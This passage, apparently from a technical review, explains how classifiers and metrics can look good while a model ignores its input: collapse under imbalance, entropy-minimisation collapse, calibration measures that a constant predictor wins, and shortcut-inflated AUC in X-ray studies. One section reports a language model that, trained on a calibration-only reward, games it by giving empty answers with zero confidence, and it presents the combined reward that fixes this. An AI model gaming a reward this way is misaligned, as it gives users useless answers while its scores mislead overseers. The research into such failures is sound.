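*Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) extended the result to classes of any size, for networks whose features cannot be negative. Classes that don't exceed a minimum number of examples become indistinguishable from one another. If even the largest class is too small, the optimal weights and features are all zero, and the model gives every class the same probability because it has no bias terms. The paper recommends weakening the regularisation.

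Other results partly support that advice. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) showed in *Imbalance Trouble* that as the penalty approaches zero, the arrangement of weights and features follows the same rule whatever the imbalance. But Fang and colleagues had warned that no fixed penalty, however small, is safe, because the imbalance can always be larger. Hong and Ling proved that the effect of a fixed imbalance ratio fades as the dataset grows, but only if the penalty shrinks in proportion to the number of examples. If the penalty stays the same, the threshold √*n*/*N* falls as the data grow, and collapse becomes more likely.

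A filter that sorts harmful messages into many kinds can confuse rare kinds with one another, whereas a filter with only two classes cannot, because it has a single minority class. This confusion would barely raise the average loss. If two kinds of harm each make up 0.05% of messages, a filter that cannot tell them apart has a log loss at most 0.001 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0007 higher than one that separates them perfectly.

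### Unfamiliar inputs

A model can also respond to its input during testing and stop doing so in use. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that on inputs unlike the training data, a neural network's predictions often approach a constant close to the one that minimises the training loss. For log loss, the best constant is the class frequencies in the training data. This finding contrasts with the widespread belief that networks make erratic and overconfident predictions on such inputs.

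They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on altered or different data, such as sketches for a model trained on photographs. To measure how unfamiliar the new data were, they trained a small separate model to distinguish them from the training data. The more easily it could do this, the closer the original models' predictions came to the best constant prediction.

In Kang and colleagues' explanation, the weights of a trained network respond mainly to patterns like those in the training data. An unfamiliar input contains less of these patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constant bias terms dominate the output. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, leaving only these constants, the output closely matched the best constant prediction. The tendency has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead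 the model. Kang and colleagues do not claim to know exactly when it holds.

A message filter that behaved this way would give a score near 0.10 to messages in a language absent from its training data, and a threshold of 0.30 would let them all through. If the developers had oversampled harmful messages until they made up half of the training data, the score would be near 0.50 and the filter would block them all. Neither problem would show up in a test on familiar messages.

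Developers can use this by choosing a loss for which the best constant output is a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues trained models to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With many classes, the best constant policy is to decline, so a model that reverts to that policy declines to answer.

### When the loss needs no labels

Log loss penalises a constant output wherever it disagrees with the labels. Some training methods don't use labels, and for these a constant output can be an exact optimum.

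One such loss is the entropy of the predictions, −Σ *p* ln *p* over the classes. It measures how uncertain a model is, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1. The constant filter's average entropy is 0.325 and the two-score filter's is 0.233, the same as their log losses because both filters are calibrated. A filter that gives every message a harm probability of 0 has an entropy of 0, but its log loss is infinite because 100 of the messages are harmful.

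Researchers minimise entropy to adapt a model that already works, not to train one from scratch. This is called test-time adaptation. For example, a hospital might receive a model trained on another hospital's images and have no labels for its own. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model on the incoming images to make its predictions more confident. The best-known method, Tent, changes only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a range. The reasoning is that confident predictions are more often correct, and the approach works when the data change only mildly.

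Under larger changes, the model may become confident without becoming more accurate. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes how the model can do this by enlarging all its scores, which makes the probabilities more extreme, or by shifting them all towards one dominant class. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, report that models often end up predicting a single class for all images. *RDumb* (2023) reproduced this collapse in a simple linear example with two classes, where adaptation first improved accuracy and then went past the good solution to one with low entropy and low accuracy. In real networks, the weights grew explosively only after the collapse had begun, so penalising large weights would not have prevented it.

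### One collapse, step by step

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after adaptation. They trained a network to recognise tumours in images of breast tissue from one hospital (number 2 in the dataset) and adapted it to images from other hospitals. They also adapted a model that recognises 1,000 kinds of everyday objects and scenes to photographs with artificial fog. The table gives the share of images that each model assigned to one class, measured on images not used for adaptation.

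| New data | Class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 5, the network was already classifying many tumour images as normal before any adaptation. The hospital's images looked different enough that many tumour images fell in the region of the feature space that the network treated as normal. The network called 85.0% of the images normal when only 49.6% were, so it must have missed at least 70% of the tumours.

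Adaptation then made this worse. Tent does not change the last layer, so the boundary between "normal" and "tumour" stayed where it was, and the network could become more confident only by moving images away from it. Images with similar features move together, so the misplaced tumour images moved deeper into the normal region along with the normal ones and pulled nearby ambiguous images across the boundary. Each update started from more lopsided predictions and shifted them further in the same direction, until the network classified every image as normal.

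At hospital 4, the initial bias was much smaller, and the same procedure improved the predictions. Nielen and colleagues conclude that the bias before adaptation is the root cause of collapse and that entropy minimisation amplifies it. The three cases in the table are consistent with this explanation, but correcting the bias and checking whether the collapse goes away provides better evidence.

They did this by giving each image a weight inversely proportional to the share of images that the model currently assigns to the same class. If the model calls 85% of images normal and 15% tumours, each image it calls a tumour counts 5.7 times as much as one it calls normal, and the two classes contribute equally to the loss. Averaged over all pairs of hospitals, balanced accuracy was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with the reweighting. Although Tent's average was slightly above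 the unadapted one, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of a constant answer, in a substantial number of pairs. This did not happen in any pair with the reweighting.

The more established remedy is to leave out unreliable images. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) introduced SAR, a method that skips images on which the model is very uncertain and favours solutions that are stable under small parameter changes. It also restores the original model when the average entropy falls below a small threshold, because such a low loss can signal failure. SAR avoided harm in Nielen and colleagues' tests, but on the three two-class medical datasets its average accuracy was the same as with no adaptation.

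Han and colleagues instead change the loss so that a model can no longer satisfy it by giving the same output for every image. They hide progressively larger parts of each image and require the model to become less certain as more is hidden. A model that ignores the image fails this requirement because its certainty never changes.

Reweighting aims for equal contributions from all predicted classes, which is a weakness when one class is rare, as in a message filter with a base rate of 10%. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well when the mix of classes is uneven. In one test, the images were ordered so that each batch contained mostly one class, and the reweighted model reached 56% accuracy while a rival method, ROID, reached 86%. When the images arrived one at a time, ROID fell to 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes, while the reweighted model reached 58%.

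### Representations that all become the same

Developers also train networks without labels to produce representations, which are lists of features that a later classifier can use. One approach is to make the representations of similar inputs, such as two crops of the same photograph, more alike. If the loss is only the squared distance between the two representations, a network that gives every input the same representation achieves the lowest possible loss, zero. A classifier trained on that representation can learn only the class frequencies. For the 1,000 messages, its log loss could not fall below 0.325, so a small labelled test would reveal the failure.

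Contrastive losses avoid this by also pushing the representations of dissimilar inputs apart. In a common version, the network has to pick the matching input from *m* candidates. If all representations are the same, it can only guess, and the loss is ln *m*, well above that of a network that separates the candidates.

This rules out a constant as the optimum, but rare classes can still merge. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) analysed contrastive learning with one large class and several small ones of equal size. If the large class is dominant enough, the best solution puts all the small classes at a single point, directly opposite the large one. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) reviews the work on both kinds of loss and notes that most of it concerns losses averaged over the whole dataset. These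 losses weight every example equally, so large classes have the most influence.

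## Calibration: zero error without reading the input

Unlike log loss and the Brier score, calibration error doesn't penalise a filter for giving the same probability to messages with different risks. It only compares the probabilities with observed frequencies, so the constant filter gets a perfect score.

### Computing the calibration error

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, typically 10 or 15 of equal width, and sorts the messages into them by score. Each bin has a gap between its average score and the share of its messages that were harmful. ECE is the average size of this gap, weighted by the number of messages in each bin. With *N* messages in total and *nₘ* in bin *m*,

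ECE = Σ (*nₘ*/*N*) × |average score in bin *m* − share harmful in bin *m*|.

For the three filters, the calculation looks like this:

| Filter | Messages | Score | Share harmful | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-score | 160 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-score | 840 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted | 160 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.540 | 0.086 |
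| Shifted | 840 | 0.60 | 0.033 | 0.567 | 0.476 |

Apart from rounding, ECE is 0 for both the constant filter and the two-score filter, and 0.562 for the shifted filter. It correctly penalises the shifted filter for probabilities that are far too high, but it can't distinguish the two-score filter from the constant filter, which ignores the message. An operator who chose by ECE would prefer the constant filter to the shifted one, even though the shifted one catches 72 of the 100 harmful messages at a threshold of 0.80.

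*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration error differently, as the amount by which a model's loss would fall if someone replaced each of its scores with the best value for the messages that received it. For the shifted filter, replacing 0.99 with 0.45 and 0.60 with 0.033 lowers the Brier score from 0.383 to 0.067. The constant filter's only score, 0.10, is already the best value, so its calibration error is zero.

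ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a filter gives 500 messages a score of 0.05 and another 500 a score of 0.15, but the lower-scored group contains 75 harmful messages and the higher-scored group only 25. With ten equal bins, the groups fall into different bins and ECE is 0.10. With five, they share a bin, the errors cancel out, and ECE is 0.

Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If the evaluator groups only messages with identical scores, the constant filter still has an ECE of 0. But if someone adds a different, tiny amount to each of its 1,000 scores, every message forms its own group. The gap is then about 0.9 for each harmful message and 0.1 for each harmless one, so ECE rises to about 0.18 although the probabilities have barely changed. Berta and colleagues note that binned ECE tends to overestimate the true calibration error. Their method avoids bins by fitting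 the best replacement scores on some of the data and measuring the improvement on the rest. On average, the resulting estimate is no higher than the true error.

### How a constant can beat the true probabilities

On a finite test set, then, a constant prediction can have a lower calibration error than the true probabilities. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which each case has its own probability, drawn at random between 1/3 and 2/3. They compare a predictor that reports these probabilities with one that always predicts 0.5.

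If ECE groups only identical scores, the first predictor's error is at least 1/3 however large the test set is. Almost every case has a different score, so the evaluator compares each score, which is between 1/3 and 2/3, with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the average gap is about 0.48. The second predictor's error is the difference between 0.5 and the share of positive cases, which averages about 0.013 for 1,000 cases and shrinks as the test set grows. Even a constant slightly above 0.5, which isn't calibrated, has a lower ECE than the true probabilities.

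Ten equal bins reduce the difference but don't remove it. The true probabilities then fall into four bins, each with its own sampling error. For 1,000 cases, the expected ECE of the true probabilities is about 0.025, roughly twice that of the constant prediction.

Hartline and colleagues prove more generally that replacing every prediction in a set with the set's average never increases the calibration error, whatever the outcomes. This holds for ECE, with or without bins, and for the smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration, two measures designed to avoid ECE's sudden jumps.

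Replacing every prediction with the overall average score cannot increase binned ECE. Each bin's gap is its average score minus its share of positive cases, and ECE adds up the absolute values of these gaps, weighted by the share of cases in each bin. When all the predictions are the same, every case falls in one bin, whose gap is the overall average score minus the overall share of positive cases. This equals the weighted sum of the original gaps with their signs, so gaps in opposite directions cancel and its absolute value cannot exceed the original ECE.

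The constant in this theorem is the average of the model's predictions. If the model reports the true probabilities, that average is close to the base rate. A developer who tunes a good model to reduce its measured calibration error therefore has a reason to make its predictions more uniform.

### A measure on which the truth cannot lose

A calibration measure is truthful if no other predictions have a lower expected error than the true probabilities. Hartline and colleagues constructed one that meets this condition exactly, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). To compute it, an evaluator

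1. picks a boundary between 0 and 1 at random and splits the cases into those with scores below it and those with scores at or above it,
2. adds up score minus outcome over all the cases in each part and squares each of the two totals,
3. adds the two squares and divides by the square of the number of cases, and
4. averages the result over all possible boundaries, which has an exact formula and needs no simulation.

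Unlike ordinary binned measures, ATB doesn't divide each bin's total by the bin's size. If the scores are the true probabilities, an outcome with probability *p* differs from its score only by chance, with variance *p*(1 − *p*). Variances of independent outcomes add, so the expected square of a bin's total is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over its cases. Adding the two bins gives the sum over all cases, wherever the boundary lies. A predictor therefore gains nothing by moving cases into the same bin, and scores that add up to the wrong total in a bin only increase the expected error. Dividing by bin size would reward putting cases together, because a few large bins would then have a lower expected error than many small ones.

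The smallest example has two cases with probabilities of 25% and 75%. One predictor outputs these probabilities, and the other outputs 50% for both. The table shows ECE without bins and ATB for each possible outcome.

| Positive cases | Chance | ECE, constant | ECE, truth | ATB, constant | ATB, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3/16 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.203 |
| Both | 3/16 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.203 |
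| Only the 75% case | 9/16 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Only the 25% case | 1/16 | 0 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.141 |
| Expected error | | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Predicting the true probabilities gives twice the expected ECE of predicting the constant. The two tie on ATB. They tie on ATB for any fixed set of cases if the constant is the average of the true probabilities, because both sets of predictions then have the same total.

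When the test cases are a random sample, nobody can set the constant to that exact average in advance, and predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. But the difference can be tiny. Hartline and colleagues show that a calibrated predictor's expected ATB is its Brier score divided by the number of cases. For 1,000 randomly drawn messages, the expected ATB is 0.000090 for the constant filter and 0.000067 for the two-score filter, compared with about 0.284 for the shifted filter. The constant filter's ATB has a standard deviation of about 0.00013 across test sets, several times the difference between the first two filters. A larger test set doesn't help, because the difference and the random variation are both inversely proportional to its size.

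Truthfulness removes the reward for flattening good predictions, but it doesn't make ATB a test of whether a filter reads its input. No calibration measure that meets the usual requirements could test for that. Hartline and colleagues require the error of every calibrated predictor to approach zero as the test set grows. A constant equal to the base rate is calibrated, so its error must approach zero too. The Brier score, which is also truthful, can expose the constant filter because it fails this requirement. For the same reason, they don't count it as a calibration measure.

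### A baseline that ranked first

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on two-class problems with tabular data, including widely used tree-based models and recent neural networks. One was a baseline that always predicted the class frequencies. It had the best average rank (3.16) on ECI, a calibration index related to ECE, but on log loss it tended to beat only three of the other 20 classifiers. It also needed the least computing time, so someone choosing a model on calibration and speed would have picked it.

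The test somewhat favoured the baseline. The researchers split each dataset so that every part had almost the same class frequencies, so the baseline's constant was close to the right value for the test data. In use, the base rate can change. If harmful messages rose from 10% to 15% of traffic, the constant filter's ECE would go from 0 to 0.05. The index still gave some information about model quality, since four of the best models on log loss also ranked near the top on it.

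The study mainly compared recalibration methods, which adjust a trained model's probabilities using held-out data. These methods often made log loss worse. The long-established Platt scaling lowered log loss in 49.8% of cases, and isotonic regression raised it slightly on average. The two best methods, Venn–Abers predictors and beta calibration, lowered it by about 14% on average, but several of the strongest models rarely benefited from any recalibration.

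### Trivial recalibration

A recalibration method can also look excellent because it makes every confidence value the same. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) deliberately built such a method, called mean replacement. It exploits a common way of measuring calibration with many classes, which considers only the model's top choice and its confidence in that choice. Mean replacement keeps the top choice and reports the model's accuracy on held-out data as the confidence for every input.

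They tested it on an image classifier with 1,000 classes, using 10,000 images for recalibration and 40,000 for testing:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 85.14% | 0.0942 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.0259 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 0.0453 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 0.0506 | infinite | 0.272 |
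| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.0018 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

Temperature scaling, the standard recalibration method for neural networks, makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single fitted amount. Mean replacement had the same accuracy as temperature scaling and less than a tenth of its ECE, so it would look like a large advance in a paper that reported only those two measures. But mean replacement's log loss and Brier score were worse than with no recalibration.

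Some of the increase in log loss comes from how Chidambaram and Ge assigned probability to the other classes. Mean replacement sets only the confidence in the top choice, so they had to decide how to divide the rest, and they divided it equally among the remaining 999 classes. Whenever the top choice was wrong, the true class had a probability of only about 0.00015, which gives a log loss of 8.8. A less crude division would have reduced the loss, but the confidence would still be useless for deciding which answers to check.

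At a threshold of 0.30, 88.4% of the two-score filter's decisions are correct. If the filter reported 88.4% confidence in each decision, its ECE would also be 0 and its accuracy would not change. But a moderator would no longer see that only 45% of the decisions to block are correct, compared with 96.7% of the decisions to let a message through.

Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers on calibration that reported only accuracy, ECE and closely related measures. They recommend always reporting log loss or the Brier score as well, though they do not dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed. They also recommend matching the calibration measure to the loss, for example by reporting the squared version of ECE with the Brier score.

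An evaluator can follow this advice even if a service hides its probabilities, as long as the service lets users set the threshold. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one decision per message. The evaluator draws a random threshold *t* between 0 and 1 for each message and checks whether the filter blocks it. The penalty is 2(1 − *t*) for a harmful message that gets through, 2*t* for a harmless message that the filter blocks, and zero for a correct decision. The average penalty is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score, though it is noisier than an estimate computed from the probabilities.

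When there are many classes, it matters which Brier score the evaluator reports. The full score uses all the probabilities, while the top-class score only compares the model's confidence in its top choice with whether that choice was correct. Chidambaram and Ge show that a model that is always wrong can do very well on the top-class score. With 1,000 classes, it could choose a wrong class every time with a confidence of 0.0011, just above the probability it gives to each of the others. Its success rate is zero, so its top-class score is 0.0011 squared, or about 0.000001. Its full Brier score is about 1, because it always gives the true class a probability near zero.

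### Rewarding calibration during training

That loophole becomes more serious when developers use the score as a training target. Many language models learn to answer questions through reinforcement learning, which gives each answer a numerical reward and makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so this reward does not encourage the model to report its uncertainty.

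Suppose the model also states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and the developers reward only its calibration, with −(*q* − 1)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the best confidence to state is *p*. The expected reward is then −*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. An answer that is 60% likely to be correct has an expected reward of −0.24, while an empty answer, which is always wrong, gets a reward of 0 if the model states zero confidence. So when the model can't answer a question with certainty, its best policy is to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state zero confidence in it.

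Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solved this by adding the two rewards together:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (*q* − (1 if correct, otherwise 0))².

The best confidence is still *p*, because the new term doesn't depend on *q*. The expected reward becomes *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which increases with *p*, so the best answer is now the one most likely to be correct. The table gives the expected reward when the stated confidence equals *p*. Its last column uses log loss instead of squared error for the calibration part.

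| Chance of being correct | Correctness only | Calibration only | Correctness + squared error | Correctness + log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work in this role because a model with less than about a 65% chance of being correct would earn more from a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. At any given confidence *p*, the calibration penalty for a correct answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong answer by more than λ, the reward for a correct answer. For squared error, the difference is (1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*, which is never more than 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For log loss, it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no fixed λ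 is enough.

The size of λ matters for the squared error too. If a correct answer earned only 0.5, the expected reward would be *p*² − 0.5*p*, and a deliberately wrong answer would earn more whenever *p* was below 0.5. Even with λ = 1, the incentive to improve accuracy is weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of being correct from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward for correctness alone but only 0.0075 to the combined reward.

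A filter with two classes can't give an answer that is sure to be wrong unless it knows the right one, so its problem is slightly different. If a message is 45% likely to be harmful, "harmful" with a confidence of 0.45 and "harmless" with a confidence of 0.55 get the same calibration reward. A filter trained on that reward alone could call every message harmful and vary only its confidence. Adding the correctness reward favours the likelier class.

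### What happened when researchers tried it

Damani and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset in which answers depend on facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would face different degrees of uncertainty. In the results below, AUC compares the stated confidence of correct and wrong answers.

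| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Calibration only, applied to the whole output | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | undefined |
| Calibration only, not applied to the answer | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The second row shows the predicted collapse. The model started as the one in the first row, which had 63% accuracy, and ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its ECE and Brier score were both perfect. The Brier score didn't reveal the failure because it measured only the confidence in the model's own answer, as in the example of the model that is always wrong.

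Applying the calibration reward only to the output after the answer prevented the collapse, but the resulting confidence was hardly informative. A model with 62% accuracy that always stated a confidence of 0.62 would have the same Brier score as the third row, 0.24, and a lower ECE. By this standard, the combined reward also helped less than the fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 suggests. Its Brier score of 0.21 is a modest improvement on 0.24, and the AUC of 0.69 is better evidence that the confidence depends on the question.

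The version with log loss collapsed in one experiment but not in another. In a small prediction game whose instructions allowed an invalid answer with zero confidence, the model gave that answer almost every time and its accuracy fell to 0, while the version with squared error reached 34.4%. On HotpotQA, the log loss version reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07. Damani and colleagues think the data and model size determine whether the collapse occurs. The proof shows which policy receives the highest reward, but it doesn't show whether training will find that policy.

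On mathematics problems, the combined reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 73%. A separate model trained to judge the answers achieved the same ECE and a higher AUC (0.78 compared with 0.67), but required running two large models. The benefit also varied between language models. With the newer Qwen3-8B, ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combined reward and also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

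On six other datasets, the model trained on HotpotQA with the combined reward had an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone. The second model stated a confidence of 85% to 100% on almost every question in every dataset. It appeared well calibrated on one of the six, CommonsenseQA, only because it happened to answer about 90% of those questions correctly.

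## Discrimination: what ranking measures catch and what they miss

A filter that ignores its input and gives every message the same score can have a calibration error of zero, but it cannot rank harmful messages above harmless ones. Measures of discrimination depend only on that ranking, so they expose this failure. They do not show whether the scores can be used as probabilities or which part of the input produces a good ranking.

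### Counting pairs

The most common of these measures is AUC, the chance that a random harmful message gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The 1,000 messages form 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. The constant filter ties on all of them, so its AUC is 0.5. The two-score filter does better:

| Score of harmful message | Score of harmless message | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
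|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.033 | 72 × 812 = 58,464 | 1 | 58,464 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 72 × 88 = 6,336 | 0.5 | 3,168 |
| 0.033 | 0.033 | 28 × 812 = 22,736 | 0.5 | 11,368 |
| 0.033 | 0.45 | 28 × 88 = 2,464 | 0 | 0 |

The credits add up to 73,000, and 73,000/90,000 = 0.811.

AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful messages a filter blocks against the share of harmless messages it blocks, at every possible threshold. Prati and Johari (2026) show in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that AUC does not depend on the base rate. It compares pairs of one harmful and one harmless message, so if only 1% of messages were harmful but the mix of scores within each class stayed the same, the expected AUC would still be 0.811. A constant classifier gets an AUC of 0.5 on any dataset, whereas its accuracy and F1 vary with the class shares.

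The shifted filter ranks the messages in the same order as the two-score filter, with the same ties, so its AUC is also 0.811. Any other change that preserves the order and ties of the scores also leaves AUC unchanged. An evaluator who looked only at AUC would not learn that the shifted filter blocks all 1,000 messages at a threshold of 0.50.

### The model that AUC describes

Recalibrating the shifted filter would turn it into the two-score filter without changing its AUC. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that AUC measures the ideally calibrated version of a model, not the one people will use.

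Flores and colleagues also show that a calibrated model's AUC is an average of the accuracy of its decisions at different base rates, assuming someone corrects its probabilities for each one. For the two-score filter, the base rates are 12.0% (weighted 41%) and 76.3% (weighted 59%). The corrected filter would be 88.0% and 76.3% accurate at these base rates, so its AUC is the weighted average, 0.811. The model's scores determine the base rates and the weights, so the operator doesn't choose either. Flores and colleagues conclude that AUC averages over different conditions for different models, which makes comparisons unreliable. This is a good objection to using AUC to summarise decisions, but as a summary of ranking, AUC still means the same thing for every model.

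One of their examples uses a public intensive care dataset to predict deaths in hospital. AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the predicted probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. The dataset includes few African American patients who died, so the result may not generalise to other patients.

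Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, advise against AUC for any system whose final output is a decision, because AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but users experience only one. AUC is more suitable when people use only the order of the scores, for example when moderators start with the highest-scoring messages and stop when they run out of time.

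### A good ranking from the wrong part of the input

Suppose the earlier filter that detects a forum's footer ignores everything else. If 70% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones have the footer, its AUC is 0.5 + (0.70 − 0.01)/2 = 0.845, higher than the two-score filter's 0.811. If the footer is equally common among harmful and harmless messages when the filter is in use, its AUC on those messages will be 0.5.

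Something similar happened with chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and also tested them on images from a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

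A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. A model that ignored the X-rays and ranked cases by the average pneumonia rate at their hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

The trivial model did so well because about 91% of the positive images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the negative ones from the NIH. Roughly 73% of all pairs therefore compared a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative, and a model that recognised only the hospital would rank all of these correctly. It would tie on the 25% of pairs in which both images came from the same hospital and rank fewer than 2% incorrectly.

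The trained network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. If it ordered nearly all the pairs of Mount Sinai positives and NIH negatives correctly, its overall AUC would be about 0.93, which is what Zech and colleagues measured. The difference between the hospitals had inflated the overall AUC to 0.931. The network's AUC of 0.815 in Indiana is close to its AUC within Mount Sinai, so it was not necessarily worse at detecting pneumonia in Indiana. The Indiana result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the images there were positive.

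A network trained to identify the hospital from an X-ray was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal marker in the picture to show left and right, and its style varied by hospital, but most small regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so even a model built for one hospital could use the scanner as a cue for pneumonia.

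Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem by drawing groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how many of the cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, source hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
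| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the AUC was at the source hospitals and the lower it was in Indiana. A developer who chose among these five models by their AUC at the source hospitals would have picked the one with the lowest AUC in Indiana.

Testing at a new hospital can reveal some shortcuts, but not all. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied models trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. The models lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. But neural networks can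 detect a patient's sex and position from an X-ray at any hospital. If these are also related to the diagnosis at the new hospital, a model that relies on them will keep a high AUC there.

### Removing the image or the sentence

A more direct check is to remove the part of the input that should carry the answer. In speech research, patients and healthy volunteers often make their recordings in different rooms. Ferrer and colleagues suggest training a classifier on only the silent parts. If it predicts the diagnosis better than chance, the recording conditions are correlated with the diagnosis.

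Researchers have long used such tests on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained a model on SNLI, a large collection of such pairs. The model was right 91% of the time with both sentences and 70% with only the hypothesis, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. Paid workers had written the hypotheses to fit each label, and their habits left clues to the label. Words such as "no" and "sleeping" often appeared in contradictions.

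Having language models write the sentences doesn't solve this. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained two classifiers on the hypotheses in SNLI. The classifiers scored 64% and 72% on SNLI's test hypotheses, but 82% and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4's hypotheses contain similar patterns to the human-written ones.

For models that answer questions about images, the equivalent test is to ask the question without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with four leading models from 2025 and six benchmarks, three medical and three general. The models received the usual questions with no hint that the images were missing. On average, they kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The table shows results for two of the models, calculated from the published counts.

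| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
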